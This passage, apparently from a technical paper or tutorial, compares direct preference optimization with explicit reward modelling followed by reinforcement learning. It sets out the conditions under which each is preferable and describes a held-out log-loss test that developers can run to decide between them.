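If the reward and the policy share fixed features and the developer can compute the reweighted policy exactly, neither method has a statistical advantage. DPO is then attractive because it avoids the second training stage.

Reward modelling makes more sense when labels are scarce and a simple reward probably explains people's choices, especially if sampling from the policy takes little compute. It also makes more sense when the policy class is too restricted to reproduce the choice rates but the reward model can represent the reward. DPO makes more sense when the policy is much more expressive than any reward model that is practical to train, for example when the reward is a linear layer on frozen features but the whole policy is trainable. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend DPO when the policy class can capture people's preferences. They favour reward modelling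 when robustness to misspecification matters, but that holds only if the reward model itself is correctly specified.

Developers can test this on their own data by comparing the held-out log loss of a DPO policy's implied reward with that of an explicit reward model trained on the same labels. The comparison is possible because the implied reward also predicts a choice for any pair of responses to the same prompt. The held-out pairs should include responses from the trained policies, since training shifts their responses away from the original data. If the explicit reward model has clearly lower loss on these pairs, the reinforcement learning stage is worth running, provided the policy can make use of the better reward.
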